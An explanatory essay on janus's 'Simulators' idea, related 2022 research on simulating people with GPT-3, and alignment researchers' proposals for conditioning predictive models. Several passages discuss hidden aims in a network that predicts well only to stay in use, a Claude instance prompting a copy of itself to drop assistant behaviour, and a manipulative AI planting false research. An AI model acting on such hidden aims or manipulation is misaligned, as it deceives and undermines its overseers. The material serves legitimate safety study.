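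janus connected this to corrigibility, the quality of a system that lets people correct it or switch it off. GPT's users decide what the prompt contains and can cut or end the text whenever they like, and training never gave GPT a reason to control either. janus was careful to call this corrigible only in a negative sense. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had described a stronger version in which the system positively wants people to be able to correct it, and nothing suggested that GPT did. janus added that a simulated character might try to control the prompt, if it knew what was happening.

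The footnotes and comments raise several difficulties. One is that GPT's training is less short-sighted than "next-token prediction" suggests. As janus had told Jermyn, training also adjusts the computation at early tokens to help predict later ones. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* claims that a model will give up some accuracy on one token to gain more later, while *Simulator framing and confusions about LLMs* guesses that the indirect effect on the early tokens themselves isn't huge.

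Researchers later tested how much this matters by training some models with those adjustments blocked. With artificial data, they found clear evidence that ordinary training makes models prepare for later tokens. With natural language, their results better fit the simpler explanation that the numbers that help with the next token also happen to help with later ones. Either way, the model is preparing for a text it can't alter, so this objection weakens the description of GPT as short-sighted much more than it weakens the claim about power.

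"Simulators" raises another difficulty in a footnote. Log loss scores a prediction without regard to its consequences, but it doesn't constrain how the network computes that prediction. Because the computation is a means to the prediction, training may favor inner processes that behave like a planner, for example by seeking out useful information in the context or saving effort for the hardest part of the problem.

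A short-sighted objective also does not guarantee a short-sighted model, as Jermyn and janus had agreed in the comments. Two networks could make identical predictions on every training text even if one had no aims and the other predicted well because good predictions would keep it in use until it could do something else. Their losses would be equal, so training would not favor the first. This argument does not predict any specific danger. janus added in a footnote that if GPT did come to care about consequences, there was no particular reason to expect it to care about predicting text.

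### Predictors whose forecasts change the world

The claim about power also depends on the fact that GPT's output did not influence its training data. janus later explained that a predictor within the world it predicts can reduce its errors either by adjusting its predictions or by changing the world to match them. A predictor that training keeps separate from the world is "consequence-blind".

For example, suppose a system forecasts whether customers will rush to withdraw their money from a bank, and the customers read the forecast. If it publishes a probability of 30 per cent, they stay fairly calm, and a bank run happens 30 per cent of the time. If it publishes 95 per cent, they panic, and a run happens 95 per cent of the time. Both forecasts are accurate, but the expected loss is 0.611 nats for the first and 0.199 for the second, because a near-certain event is easier to predict. Training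 that scored the published forecasts would therefore favor causing the panic, while training on old records, which the forecasts can't affect, would not.

GPT's output reaches later training data indirectly, because people publish it on the web. A commenter asked whether this could create a feedback loop, and janus thought it a legitimate problem that people might dismiss because it sounded absurd. They thought it would probably be a very bad idea, for instance, to ask future models billions of times to write as misaligned agents. The next model's training would still not reward it for influencing those texts, since they would be fixed by the time it trained on them. But the texts would change which characters it learned to write.

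The claim about power holds for the assistants of 2025 and 2026 only in the first stage of training, before developers start rewarding the model for the results of its actions.

### BERT, GANs, SimCity and the imagination

An appendix to the essay uses six properties to compare GPT with other things that people might call simulators. janus didn't think the category had a sharp boundary, and the comparison, part of which appears here, shows how much something can differ from GPT and still resemble it.

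| System | Learns from unlabelled data | Training pushes it to match the data's probabilities | Naturally continues its own output | Distinct from the things it simulates | Involves chance | Treats its input as partial evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| BERT | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GANs | Yes | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human imagination | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
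| Physics | Not applicable | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| SimCity | Not applicable | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Game of Life | Not applicable | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, was trained to fill in words hidden in the middle of sentences. It learned a great deal about language, but filling a gap doesn't lead to another prediction the way predicting the next word of a story does. GANs are doubtful cases for a different reason. In theory, a perfect GAN would also reproduce the data's probabilities, but GAN training never directly measures how close the model has come. The human imagination continues its own scenes and works from partial information, but innate structure and rewards have probably shaped it alongside prediction, so janus did not attribute the simulation objective to it.

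The last column explains most of what is strange about GPT. SimCity, a town-building computer game, stores every house, road and power line. If the player removes a power station, fixed rules determine which houses go dark. GPT gets a sentence such as "The lights went out" and has to estimate what kind of situation it comes from. It could be a storm, an unpaid bill or the start of a play, and the next sentence depends on which seems most likely. In the essay's full comparison, the only other system with all six properties is the part of some reinforcement learning systems that predicts how the environment will respond to an action. It also learns from records of what happened next.

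### Missing context and limited data

Along with the comparison to physics, janus listed questions that the theory did not answer. One was what happens when the training text leaves out information that determined how it continued, as it usually does. A reporter who was in the room can write down what the mayor said, but the model has only the words before the quotation. A predictor cannot distinguish missing information from chance. Suppose half the texts with a certain beginning come from a writer who always continues with "yes" and half from one who always continues with "no". The best possible loss on that word is 0.693 nats without the writer's name and zero with it. Much of the randomness in GPT's "physics" therefore comes from missing information about who was writing and why.

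Text may reveal more of the missing context than people expect. janus later gave gpt-4-base a LessWrong comment by Gwern, followed by a line introducing the author's name. The model gave about 92 per cent probability to tokens that began Gwern's name. After a comment by Beth Barnes, who works on testing AI systems, it gave "Beth" only 5.9 per cent, but this was about 1,100 times the probability it gave "Beth" after Gwern's comment. The weaker base model davinci-002 gave Gwern's name only about 1.3 per cent. Jacob Pfau, replying to janus, called Gwern a particularly easy case because he had written more than 11,000 comments on LessWrong. The comparison of the two probabilities for "Beth" is less open to that objection, but it rests on only two comments.

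A second problem arises when the training data cover only some of the possible conditions, because many different laws can fit those data and disagree elsewhere. A model trained only on sums with short numbers could store a table of answers or learn to carry digits, and its loss would be the same. The two methods would give different answers on sums with long numbers. A low loss therefore doesn't show which law the model has learned, and the difference would matter for prompts unlike anything in the training data.

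janus also asked whether a simulator and an agent would still differ if all the training data came from an agent that was very good at maximizing a reward. A perfect predictor of a perfect chess player would play perfect chess. On familiar positions nobody could distinguish it from a program trained to win. They might still differ in a strange position that the player would never have reached, where one network would be estimating what the player would do and the other would be looking for a win. The essay didn't settle whether they would.

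### What later training does to a simulator

The essay mentioned RLHF only briefly, as one of several methods that might move a model away from the simulation objective. A commenter was surprised, since OpenAI was planning to rely on RLHF, and asked for more. janus answered that the subject was a very high priority, and that they had said little because Conjecture was already running a project on it. They suspected that learning from data alone would be safer. They also complained that existing RLHF training made a model's writing less varied, and so less useful to them for exploring ideas.

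Bereska and Gavves take a firmer position than the essay, describing RLHF as a process that builds an agent on top of GPT. They don't count GPT-4 as a GPT model in their sense, because OpenAI had trained it further towards other objectives. They also write that RLHF directly optimizes a model to deceive the people who judge it. That goes too far, because judges reward answers they approve of, and they can approve of true answers as well as deceptive ones. The risk is that judges who can't tell the two apart will reward both.

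A later observation suggests that this training doesn't remove the simulator completely. janus reported that assistants such as Anthropic's Claude sometimes revert to writing like base models, and that certain prompts can cause this. In one experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was operating a computer under janus's supervision and wrote a script that sent prompts to another copy of itself. The prompts were formatted as a request to display an existing file, and the copy continued the text much as a base model would instead of replying as an assistant. janus vouched for the account, but it is an anecdote and doesn't show how much of the original model's range such prompts can recover.

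## Simulated people in academic papers of 2022

In the essay, janus named one published work that already treated GPT as a simulator, a paper from August 2022 about planning online communities. Other researchers outside the alignment forums reached similar ideas in the same months. Most of them wanted to use GPT-3 in place of people who would be expensive or impossible to recruit, so they compared the simulated people with real ones, which the essay had not done.

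### A planned forum with generated members

Anyone who starts an online community has to write its rules before seeing how members behave. In *Social Simulacra*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2022) asked whether GPT-3 could show a designer what might happen. Their program, SimReddit, imitates a subreddit, a discussion board on Reddit. The designer supplies the board's purpose, its rules and about ten personas, each a name with a short description such as "a tennis fan rooting for Roger Federer". GPT-3 extends the list to a thousand personas, which the program uses to generate posts and replies.

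The prompt is the opening of an imaginary document, as Gwern had recommended. It describes the persona and the rules, states that this person posted a headline to a forum with the given purpose, and ends with the opening HTML tag for the headline. GPT-3 writes the headline and the closing tag, and the program then stops it. For each reply, the program adds the conversation so far to the prompt and picks a new persona about half the time.

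A persona described as a bully and a troll called impressionist painters a bunch of idiots. After the designer added the rule "be kind", the same persona wrote that he didn't much like impressionists but could see why others might. Such rules made bad behavior less likely but didn't prevent it. Park and colleagues considered GPT-3's ability to write trolls an advantage, because designers have to prepare for them. A designer could also insert a troll or a moderator into a conversation, or use a feature called Multiverse to generate several versions of one conversation, which is a small part of what Loom does.

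The model was the original GPT-3, a base model. The researchers tested it on 50 subreddits created after GPT-3's release, so that the model could not have read them. They recruited 200 judges, who browsed each real board and then tried to pick the real conversation out of a pair. A quarter of the judges saw fakes from the full SimReddit, and the others saw fakes from a reduced version or from paid human writers. A judge who always guessed would be wrong about half the time. The last column below estimates how often judges recognized the fake, assuming they otherwise guessed.

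| Source of the fake conversation | Wrong choices | Fakes recognized |
|---|---|---|
| SimReddit | 41% | 18% |
| SimReddit without personas | 34% | 32% |
| Paid human writers | 32% | 36% |
| SimReddit without the board's purpose and rules | 21% | 58% |

GPT-3's fake conversations were harder to spot than the human ones, though the human writers were strangers who spent about ten minutes on a subject they might not have cared about. The test also covers only whether a single conversation looks plausible, and a board could have the wrong mixture of topics and quarrels even if every conversation on it were plausible. GPT-3 wrote a believable exchange about COVID vaccines although it had never read about the disease. When the researchers asked it directly what COVID-19 was, it answered that it was an amendment to the constitution of the "Federated States of Brazil".

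Sixteen people who had designed or moderated online communities then used SimReddit to plan a new subreddit, and all of them reported seeing something useful they had not expected. One who was planning a board about events in Pittsburgh found generated members looking for friends to go sightseeing with. Because all sixteen used the program, the study can't show whether they would have learned as much by reading existing boards. Park and colleagues claimed only to widen the range of possibilities a designer considers, not to predict what a real community would do.

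### Survey respondents made from backstories

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, made a stronger claim. People often complained that models trained on web text were biased. The researchers, three political scientists and three computer scientists, answered that GPT-3 had many biases, which resembled those of different groups of people, and that a suitable prompt could select one group. They named the degree of resemblance algorithmic fidelity and proposed four criteria for it:

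- Readers can't distinguish the generated text from human text.
- Readers can infer the supposed writer's background from it.
- It follows naturally from the prompt in form, tone and content.
- The relationships between background, opinions and behavior match those in human data.

"Out of One, Many" used GPT-3 to simulate people who had answered real surveys. The researchers wrote a first-person backstory from each person's answers. In one, the narrator describes himself as conservative, a strong Republican, white, male, upper-class and young. Given each backstory, GPT-3 then answered the same questions as the person. The researchers called the result a silicon sample.

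Using real respondents' backgrounds corrects for the fact that people who write on the web are not typical of the population. If *V* is a vote and *B* a background, then

P(*V*) = Σ P(*V* | *B*) × P(*B*)

The survey supplies P(*B*), the share of people with each background, and GPT-3 supplies P(*V* | *B*), how people with that background vote. Suppose 40 per cent of young people and 60 per cent of old people vote Republican, and young people wrote 70 per cent of the web text. A model that reflected its training text would give a Republican vote of 46 per cent. The correct figure for a population with equal numbers of young and old people is 50 per cent. Reweighting by the survey's shares corrects this error, but it does not correct errors in GPT-3's estimates of how each group votes.

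In their first study, GPT-3 listed four words to describe Democrats or Republicans, as the human respondents had done. The researchers paid 2,873 people to judge 7,675 lists. The judges thought that humans had written 61.7 per cent of the human lists and 61.2 per cent of GPT-3's, a difference that chance could easily explain. They guessed the writer's party correctly for 60.1 per cent of the human lists and 52.8 per cent of GPT-3's, while random guessing would have been right for 33 per cent. GPT-3's lists therefore gave some indication of the supposed writer's party, but less than the human lists did.

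The second study used three waves of the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. The backstory included party, ideology, race, age, churchgoing and other details, and ended with "In 2016, I voted for" or the equivalent for another year. The researchers compared the probabilities GPT-3 gave to the two main candidates and counted a Republican vote if the Republican candidate had more than half.

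| | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican share among survey respondents | 40.4% | 47.7% | 41.2% |
| GPT-3's average probability of a Republican vote | 39.1% | 43.2% | 47.2% |
| Silicon vote matches the person's vote | 85% | 87% | 89% |
| Same, strong partisans | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Same, independents who lean to neither party | 59% | 62% | 53% |

The tetrachoric correlation, which estimates how closely two yes-or-no answers go together, was 0.90, 0.92 and 0.94 in the three years. The researchers found the 2020 result especially encouraging because GPT-3's training text ended in 2019. But in 2020 the average was also six points too high, a large error for an election survey. The backstory's line about party probably explains much of the correlation, since a rule that every strong Republican votes Republican would also be right nearly every time. Among independents, whose party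 gives no such clue, GPT-3 did little better than chance.

Argyle and colleagues claimed fidelity only for groups, but their way of counting votes, which assigns each person the more probable vote, is better suited to predicting individuals. If 80 of 100 people with the same backstory vote Republican and GPT-3 correctly gives a probability of 0.8, the rule produces 100 Republican votes and matches 80 people. Drawing each vote at random with that probability would simulate the group better, producing about 80 Republican votes. Its agreement score would be lower, however, because it would match only 68 people on average (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68).

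In the third study, GPT-3 received a respondent's answers to eleven questions from the 2016 survey and predicted the twelfth. The researchers measured how strongly each pair of answers was related using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one. The human and silicon values differed by 0.026 on average, although errors in opposite directions would cancel out in this average. Generating the word lists for the first study had cost $29, and the researchers suggested using silicon samples to try out questions before paying for a real survey.

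### Classic experiments, and participants who knew too much

Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, reran psychology and economics experiments with language models in place of people. Their prompts ask the model to predict a person's answer instead of giving its own. For example, "The old man the boat" is a garden path sentence, a grammatical sentence that misleads readers at first, here because "man" is the verb. An ordinary test would ask the model whether the sentence is grammatical. Their prompt describes a Ms. Li judging the sentence and stops just before her verdict. A good prediction will often be that she wrongly calls it ungrammatical.

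"Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans" simulated different people by changing the name in the prompt. It combined "Mr." and "Ms." with 500 surnames, a hundred from each of five racial groups in the United States census, and ran each experiment on up to five GPT-3 models. OpenAI had further trained the most capable of these, text-davinci-002, to follow instructions.

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but people usually reject very unfair ones. Tested on 10,000 pairs of names and every whole-dollar offer, text-davinci-002 came close to human behavior. Its characters almost always accepted $5 or more and rarely accepted $0 or $1. The smallest model accepted every offer at about the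 same rate.

Names also affected the results consistently. If the second player in a pair was more likely than average to accept $2, that player was also more likely to accept $3. But the consistent results weren't necessarily accurate. Simulated men accepted a $2 offer from a woman 60 per cent of the time, while simulated women accepted one from a man 20 per cent of the time. Studies of people have found differences between the sexes in this game, but not always the same ones, so the model may have been reproducing a stereotype.

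The researchers also simulated Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which an experimenter tells the subject to give another person stronger and stronger electric shocks. In the original, the victim was an actor and the shocks were fake. GPT-3 wrote what the subject did at each of 30 shock levels, a second prompt classified the action as a shock or a refusal, and the program added the experimenter's scripted response. In Milgram's study, 26 of 40 people (65 per cent) continued to the end, compared with 75 of the 100 simulated subjects. With samples this small, a gap of ten points could easily be due to chance.

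GPT-3's training data almost certainly included accounts of Milgram's experiment, so a match with his published results might come from memorization. To address this, Aher and colleagues wrote 24 new garden path sentences, and they added an obedience scenario of their own to the revised paper, which appeared at a machine learning conference in 2023.

The revised version also contains the clearest failure. When many people estimate a quantity, the middle estimate is often close to the truth even though most individual estimates are far from it. In 1907 Francis Galton reported 787 guesses at the weight of an ox. The median was wrong by 9 pounds, but the middle half of the guesses spanned 74 pounds. Aher and colleagues asked simulated people general-knowledge questions, such as how many bones an adult human has. With text-davinci-003, ChatGPT and GPT-4, the median answer was exactly right and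 the middle half of the answers were identical. Most of the participants simulated with text-davinci-003 answered all ten questions exactly right, which no ordinary group of people would do.

They called this hyper-accuracy distortion and found that it grew as models became larger and more aligned. Size and alignment increased together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. But a base model would be expected to have an ordinary Ms. Li give an ordinary person's wrong answer, much as the larger models tested on TruthfulQA repeated popular myths. Training that rewards correct answers makes them more likely, whoever is supposed to be speaking. The 2022 version had anticipated this kind of problem, noting that a model trained to show no gender differences could not simulate the differences that psychologists had observed.

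### Andreas: predicting text by inferring its writer

These papers showed that prompts could make GPT-3 write as different people, but did not explain how a network trained only on text could do so. In *Language Models as Agent Models* (December 2022), the MIT computer scientist Jacob Andreas argued that a model predicting the next word sometimes builds a rough internal representation of the writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, which then affects what the model writes.

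His simplest example is an encyclopedia written by three types of authors. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both, including the contradictions. One author writes each article. The encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself, but an article that opens with several A statements probably has an A-type author and will probably continue with more A statements. Predicting the next statement well therefore requires working out which type of author is writing.

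Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 such articles of ten statements each, which didn't identify their authors. A simple program could identify the type of author from the network's internal state after the fifth token 98 per cent of the time. This is about as good as possible if each token is one statement and the two sets are equally large and don't overlap. O-type authors, who write a third of the articles, would then choose their first five statements from the same set one time in 16 and look like A or B authors. Even a perfect program would therefore be right only 1 − (1/3 × 1/16) ≈ 98 per cent of the time. When Andreas set the network's internal state to its average for A-type articles, it wrote A-type statements 89 per cent of the time.

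The rest of his evidence came from other people's experiments on real text:

- **Intentions.** In 2017 OpenAI researchers trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings. The value of a single unit inside it predicted whether film reviews were positive or negative with 92 per cent accuracy, and fixing that value made the network write favorable or unfavorable reviews.
- **Beliefs.** A 2021 study of text adventures and laboratory instructions recovered facts such as whether a beaker was empty from two models' internal numbers, with up to 97 per cent accuracy. After the researchers edited a full beaker to be empty, the models never wrote an instruction to pour it out.
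- **Desires.** On TruthfulQA, attributing the answers to a careful Professor Smith raised the share of true answers from about 38 to 58 per cent, and a prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20.

The first two cases include an intervention on the network, which is much stronger evidence than its output alone. But they are less direct evidence than the toy example that a model represents a writer's mind. Whether a review is favorable is a property of the text as well as of the reviewer's intention. The adventures and instructions described their worlds correctly, so the state of the beaker and the writer's belief about it were the same. The Professor Smith result did not involve examining the model's internals, and some of the gain may have come from the prompt's instruction to answer "I have no comment" when unsure.

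Andreas said that the experiments showed only limited aspects of belief and intention. He listed reasons why models still contradict themselves: writers rarely state their goals in training text, a few thousand tokens can't hold everything a person believes, and planning may need more computation than a network does for one token.

### The papers beside the essay

| Work | Who or what is simulated | How the authors check it | The model's own goals |
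|---|---|---|---|
| "Simulators" (janus) | Anything text can describe, including things that aren't agents | Argument from the training objective, and long use | No sign of any, but training might produce some |
| Park and colleagues | Invented members of a planned forum | Judges try to spot the fakes, and designers report what they learned | No claim |
| Argyle and colleagues | Groups of Americans, built from real survey respondents | Comparison with the survey answers | No claim, but many biases instead of one |
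| Aher and colleagues | Named participants in an experiment | Comparison with published results | They contrast their method with treating a model as one person with its own behavior |
| Andreas | The likely writer of a text, and people mentioned in it | Reading and changing the network's internal numbers | The model as a whole has no coherent beliefs |

janus's category is the widest. A storm in a story is a simulacrum in the essay's sense, but Andreas was mainly interested in writers, and noted that some web text comes from automated processes with no intention behind it. Park and colleagues used the word "simulacrum" differently again, for a whole generated community.

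The papers tested their simulations in different ways, and passing one test doesn't imply passing another. SimReddit's conversations could fool judges without being typical of a real board. Simulated participants who know exactly how many bones they have are less realistic, because most people don't know the number. The essay offered a single standard, that the model's probabilities should match the data. But the data are web text, which doesn't represent the public, so Argyle and colleagues had to reweight GPT-3's answers. A model could therefore meet the essay's standard perfectly and still be unreliable for surveying the country.

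Andreas came closest to janus on goals. He thought beliefs exist only for the individual agents a model is representing in a given context, which resembles the essay's distinction between the simulator and its simulacra. But he hoped text prediction would lay the groundwork for machines with explicit beliefs and goals of their own, while janus was interested in what could be done with a powerful system that had none. None of the four papers discussed janus's worry that training might leave the network with a hidden aim.

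### Role play in *Nature*

The two lines of work came together in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023), published in *Nature* later that year, which proposed describing a chatbot as playing a character. Murray Shanahan worked at DeepMind and Imperial College London, and his co-authors had written the 2021 papers on prompts and on the multiverse. If a chatbot says that it is afraid of being switched off, people can say that it is playing a character who is afraid. This lets them use ordinary words such as "afraid" and "wants" without attributing human feelings to the network. The *Nature* paper presented the idea more as advice about language than as a theory of training. Shanahan's *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) likewise presents role-play as a way to use such words with "a degree of impunity".

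*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) cites Andreas, janus and Shanahan, and examines where one role came from. An early version of an AI assistant sometimes answered as a dangerous AI whose goals differed from people's. The researchers used a method that estimates which training texts contributed most to a given output. For two such answers from a 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential texts were almost all articles about the catastrophic risks of powerful AI. This supports the view that the assistant was imitating a familiar character, though the researchers caution that role-playing is consistent with many mechanisms inside a model.

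### Whether later models vary as people do

Hyper-accuracy revealed that simulated people resemble one another too much, and better models have not removed this problem. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) tested 34 models in 45 configurations on the phonemic fluency task, in which a person names as many words as possible beginning with a given letter. People differ widely in how many words they find and which ones. Many models produced a plausible average number of words, but none reproduced the full range of human performance.

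One suspected cause of the low variation was that simulated participants who share a model also share its knowledge, whereas each human participant has their own vocabulary. The researchers therefore pooled answers from different models, but the pooled answers still varied much less than people's. Further training may reduce variation too. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (2024) states in its subtitle that alignment reduces language models' conceptual diversity, and InstructGPT's tendency to answer 63 when asked for a random number is a small example of the same effect.

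The 2025 study recommends that researchers use models as a baseline for what is typical and compare real people with it, rather than substitute models for people. This would still allow Argyle and colleagues' use of silicon samples to try out questions before a survey, but it counts against relying on them to show how much people disagree. The evidence comes from a single word task, which involves vocabulary and memory rather than opinions or votes. Results also varied considerably between models, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet came much closer to human performance than any other.

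## How alignment researchers received "Simulators" in late 2022

While the academic papers of 2022 compared simulated people with real ones, readers on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum mostly wanted to know what the simulator idea meant for controlling much more powerful AI, and whether a simulator could help with that problem. *Simulators* spread quickly among them. By 5 September, three days after its publication, LessWrong's podcast had released a 108-minute reading of the essay.

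### Praise, and the complaint that it was obvious

LessWrong's moderators curated "Simulators", meaning they recommended it to all readers, as they do with a small number of posts. The curation notice's writer felt less confused about language models after reading the essay, and liked its account of how a simulator can produce several agents at once, irrational agents, or things that aren't agents. The writer also praised the prediction orthogonality thesis, the case against Bostrom's categories, and the way janus derived these ideas from technical details, such as the fact that GPT never continues its own output during training. Charlie Steiner called the essay outstanding because it combined many earlier ideas that had never been at the front of his mind.

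Others found the argument obvious. One commenter wrote that it seemed so obvious afterwards that it was hard to see how anyone had thought otherwise, but that it was somehow not trivial. nostalgebraist later recalled being underwhelmed at first, since anybody who had worked with GPT models knew these things, but came to value the essay because it named a mistake that people had previously had to rebut from scratch each time. janus also wrote later that the essay "mostly says obvious and uncontroversial things".

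These reactions are compatible, because people who had spent months with base models had seen characters appear and vanish, while people who knew AI mainly through the theory of agents had not. Readers mostly praised the essay for its clearer vocabulary, which is weak evidence for its claims about what training produces. Some readers already disliked the word "simulator", and one proposed "speculator".

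Another commenter complained that the forum was slowly rediscovering predictive processing, the theory of the brain that janus later incorporated into their own view. The commenter suspected that letting the predictor act on the world was the only step left before AI as general as human intelligence, so they preferred not to draw much attention to it.

### Asking for research from another world

janus planned to write about conditioning, which means steering a model by choosing the text or facts it must continue from. The essay listed five recent posts on the subject. Adam Jermyn had written two, "Conditioning Generative Models" and "Conditioning Generative Models with Restrictions". The others were by a user named Jozdien, by Johannes Treutlein, and by James Lucassen and Evan Hubinger. The programme was therefore under way before "Simulators" appeared, and the essay supplied a general description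 of the kind of model it required.

If a model predicts text extremely well, a user can write a prompt that would exist only in a world where researchers had made great progress, and let the model write what comes next. Lucassen and Hubinger (2022), in *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, described the aim as plagiarizing the other world's research. Their example works like this:

1. **Choose a world.** It should be one that would produce good research, such as a world in which everyone suddenly agrees to cooperate on alignment.
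2. **Write its documents.** The user invents press statements, news articles and research publications about the agreement, and puts them at the start of the prompt.
3. **Add a title.** The prompt ends with the title of a paper, "Overview of Alignment Research 2020-2030".
4. **Run the model.** If all goes well, it writes an accurate summary of ten years of research that nobody has done.
5. **Use the ideas.** Researchers in the real world read the paper and apply it.

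Only text can pass between a simulation and the real world, so a simulated treaty binds nobody in reality, and a simulated researcher's skill is useful only as far as somebody can write it down. But a plan can be better in simulation than in reality. If a simulated project finds a solution in a way that destroys every chance of applying it there, real researchers can still read the solution.

The proposal assumes that the model is as capable as the task requires and that its only goal is to predict the current text. Lucassen and Hubinger also assumed that it never considers whether aliens might be simulating its whole world, and that it believes no human will read the output of any copy of itself in the simulated world.

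This last assumption concerns predictions that affect what they predict, as when a forecast of a bank run helps cause one. If traders read a model's forecast of a share price, several different forecasts might each come true once published, and the training data don't determine which one a pure predictor should give. This problem doesn't arise if the model predicts the price as if nobody will read the forecast.

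### When the model takes the prompt for fiction

A base model's training data contain no real news from 2035 but many stories set in the future. Suppose that for every real announcement of sudden worldwide cooperation, people have written a hundred fictional ones. A good predictor would then continue the invented announcement as a story about 99 per cent of the time, and the research in the story would only have to sound good.

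One commenter on "Simulators" thought that training on human-written text would limit both the threat and the usefulness of future models. If a user asked a very capable GPT how a superintelligent AI would take over the world, the commenter expected it to answer like a human pretending to be such an AI.

Another commenter answered that users would need cleverer conditions. Developers could label every training text with its date, its author, whether it was a scientific publication, and its citation count. To get a paper from 2040, the user would set the date to 2040 and the citation count high. The model could distinguish a novel about 2040 from a paper published in 2040 because the novel's label would give the year it was written. The commenter thought that as long as the model predicted that *Nature* would not become a crank journal within twenty years, its output would be a serious attempt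 at good science.

This would probably reduce the confusion with fiction. But no training text can have a date later than the day developers collected it, so training never tests what the model does with the label "2040". The essay had raised the same general problem, that many rules can fit the training data but give different predictions elsewhere. A developer could partly test the method by training a model on texts up to 2015, asking it for papers from 2020, and comparing them with the real ones.

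### When the model predicts a dangerous AI

Correct labels don't help if the most likely author of a paper in the simulated world is a dangerous AI. Lucassen and Hubinger focused on this possibility. If the text given to a model describes a thousand years of excellent and unexpected cooperation, the model's output may reflect an explanation for it, such as an AI that secretly controls events and writes the research itself.

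Such an AI would have a reason to fill its world with convincing but false research. It might suspect that it is in a simulation, or expect people in other worlds to simulate its world and copy the results. The false research could then get those people to build machines that serve its goals. An AI that already controlled whole galaxies would give up little by doing this for a thousand years. The real network could write the text without having any goals, because it would be predicting what this AI would write.

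Let *n* be the probability the model initially gives to a world without a manipulative AI, and *x* the probability that the user's condition would come about in such a world. Lucassen and Hubinger assumed that a manipulative AI would know which conditions people were likely to ask for and would almost certainly bring them about. By Bayes' rule, once the condition is in the prompt, the probability that the simulated world has no such AI is

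*nx* / (*nx* + 1 − *n*)

If the model starts with a 1 per cent chance of a manipulative AI (*n* = 0.99), the danger rises quickly as the condition becomes less likely:

| Chance that the condition arises without a manipulative AI | Chance that a manipulative AI controls the simulated world |
|---|---|
| 100% (no condition) | 1% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 91% |

Users therefore face a trade-off, because the conditions most likely to produce much better research than the real world's are also the most suspicious. Lucassen and Hubinger advised users to plan in detail but to put only the broadest sufficient condition in the prompt, since every extra detail makes the condition less likely. Simulating a longer period is also riskier. Even if the simulated world starts out safe, somebody in it may build a dangerous AI before the research is finished, and this is much more likely in a thousand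 years than in ten.

Lucassen and Hubinger also compared simulating a plan with carrying it out. If the plan has a probability *x* of working, and a simulation free of manipulation always yields a usable solution, simulating is better when *nx* / (*nx* + 1 − *n*) is greater than *x*, which simplifies to *x* < 2 − 1/*n*. At *n* = 0.99, people should simulate any plan with less than about a 99 per cent chance of success. At *n* = 0.6 the limit falls to 33 per cent, and at *n* = 0.5 or below they should never simulate. Lucassen and Hubinger thought that simulating was probably still better unless people had a really good plan.

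The formula also oddly favours asking the model for steps that people could do themselves. Suppose a plan has an easy step that works nine times in ten and a hard step that works one time in ten. With *n* = 0.99, asking the model for a world in which both steps worked succeeds about 90 per cent of the time. If people ask only for the hard step and do the easy one themselves, they succeed 82 per cent of the time. They then face the easy step's full 10 per cent chance of failure, while adding that step to the condition makes the simulated world only slightly more suspicious.

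These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. If a manipulative AI would bring about the requested condition only one time in ten, a condition with a natural chance of 1 per cent would carry a 9 per cent risk instead of 50. On the other hand, the formula leaves out the chance that the model writes fiction, or that an honest simulated researcher gets the answer wrong. Nobody knew how to measure *n* for a real model, so the calculation is more useful for comparing plans than for deciding whether one is safe.

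Developers could try to raise *n* by removing texts that make a dangerous AI seem likely, though this would make the model less capable. Training on more recent data lowers *n*, because the web of 2025 or 2026 contains far more text about AI, and by AI, than GPT-3's training data did.

In February 2023 several of the same people published a longer treatment, *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023). It examines what it would take to use predictive models safely if nobody had solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get a model to report what it knows. The paper describes significant opportunities in careful conditioning, but also "potentially fatal safety problems", which it says arise above all when a model predicts the output of other AI systems, perhaps without its users knowing. The programme also needs a model that only predicts,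 so it applies much better to base models than to the assistants of 2025 and 2026.

### A cure for Alzheimer's, or a story about one

When GPT-3 was still hypothetical, Steiner remarked that a predictor would repeat what people had written about curing Alzheimer's disease instead of finding a cure. He called such a model an "intuitive" oracle, as opposed to a logical one. A commenter on "Simulators" quoted this to him and asked what he now thought of training a language model by prediction alone until it reached general intelligence.

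janus agreed that he had identified an important difficulty. Besides suggesting that large models search internally, janus pointed out that a model can search on the page by writing out one step after another. If ordinary writing doesn't record the kind of search that a hard problem needs, people can record or construct examples that do. janus also allowed that the technical difficulties might make this approach uncompetitive with other methods.

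Steiner admitted he had underestimated how useful imitating human reasoning in words would be. But he still worried about whatever in the simulation would be finding the cure, even if the answer appeared in a single step.

Steiner thought that search could turn up surprising solutions but was not automatically dangerous. A model that predicts ordinary writing offers some protection against a user's carelessness, because it is unlikely to produce a plan for blowing up the world when asked for something else. He thought much of that protection would disappear once something inside the simulation was searching deeply through possible outcomes for one in which nobody has Alzheimer's. He preferred powerful optimizers that researchers could examine, try on toy problems and correct with human feedback, all of which are hard to do with a character that appears in the middle of a text. He was about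 evenly split on whether the simulator approach was really harder or just so new that little work existed on it.

A third commenter argued that a simulated scientist trying to cure Alzheimer's would need the equivalent of the laboratory, assistants and computer a human scientist would be given, including a way to run experiments in the real world.

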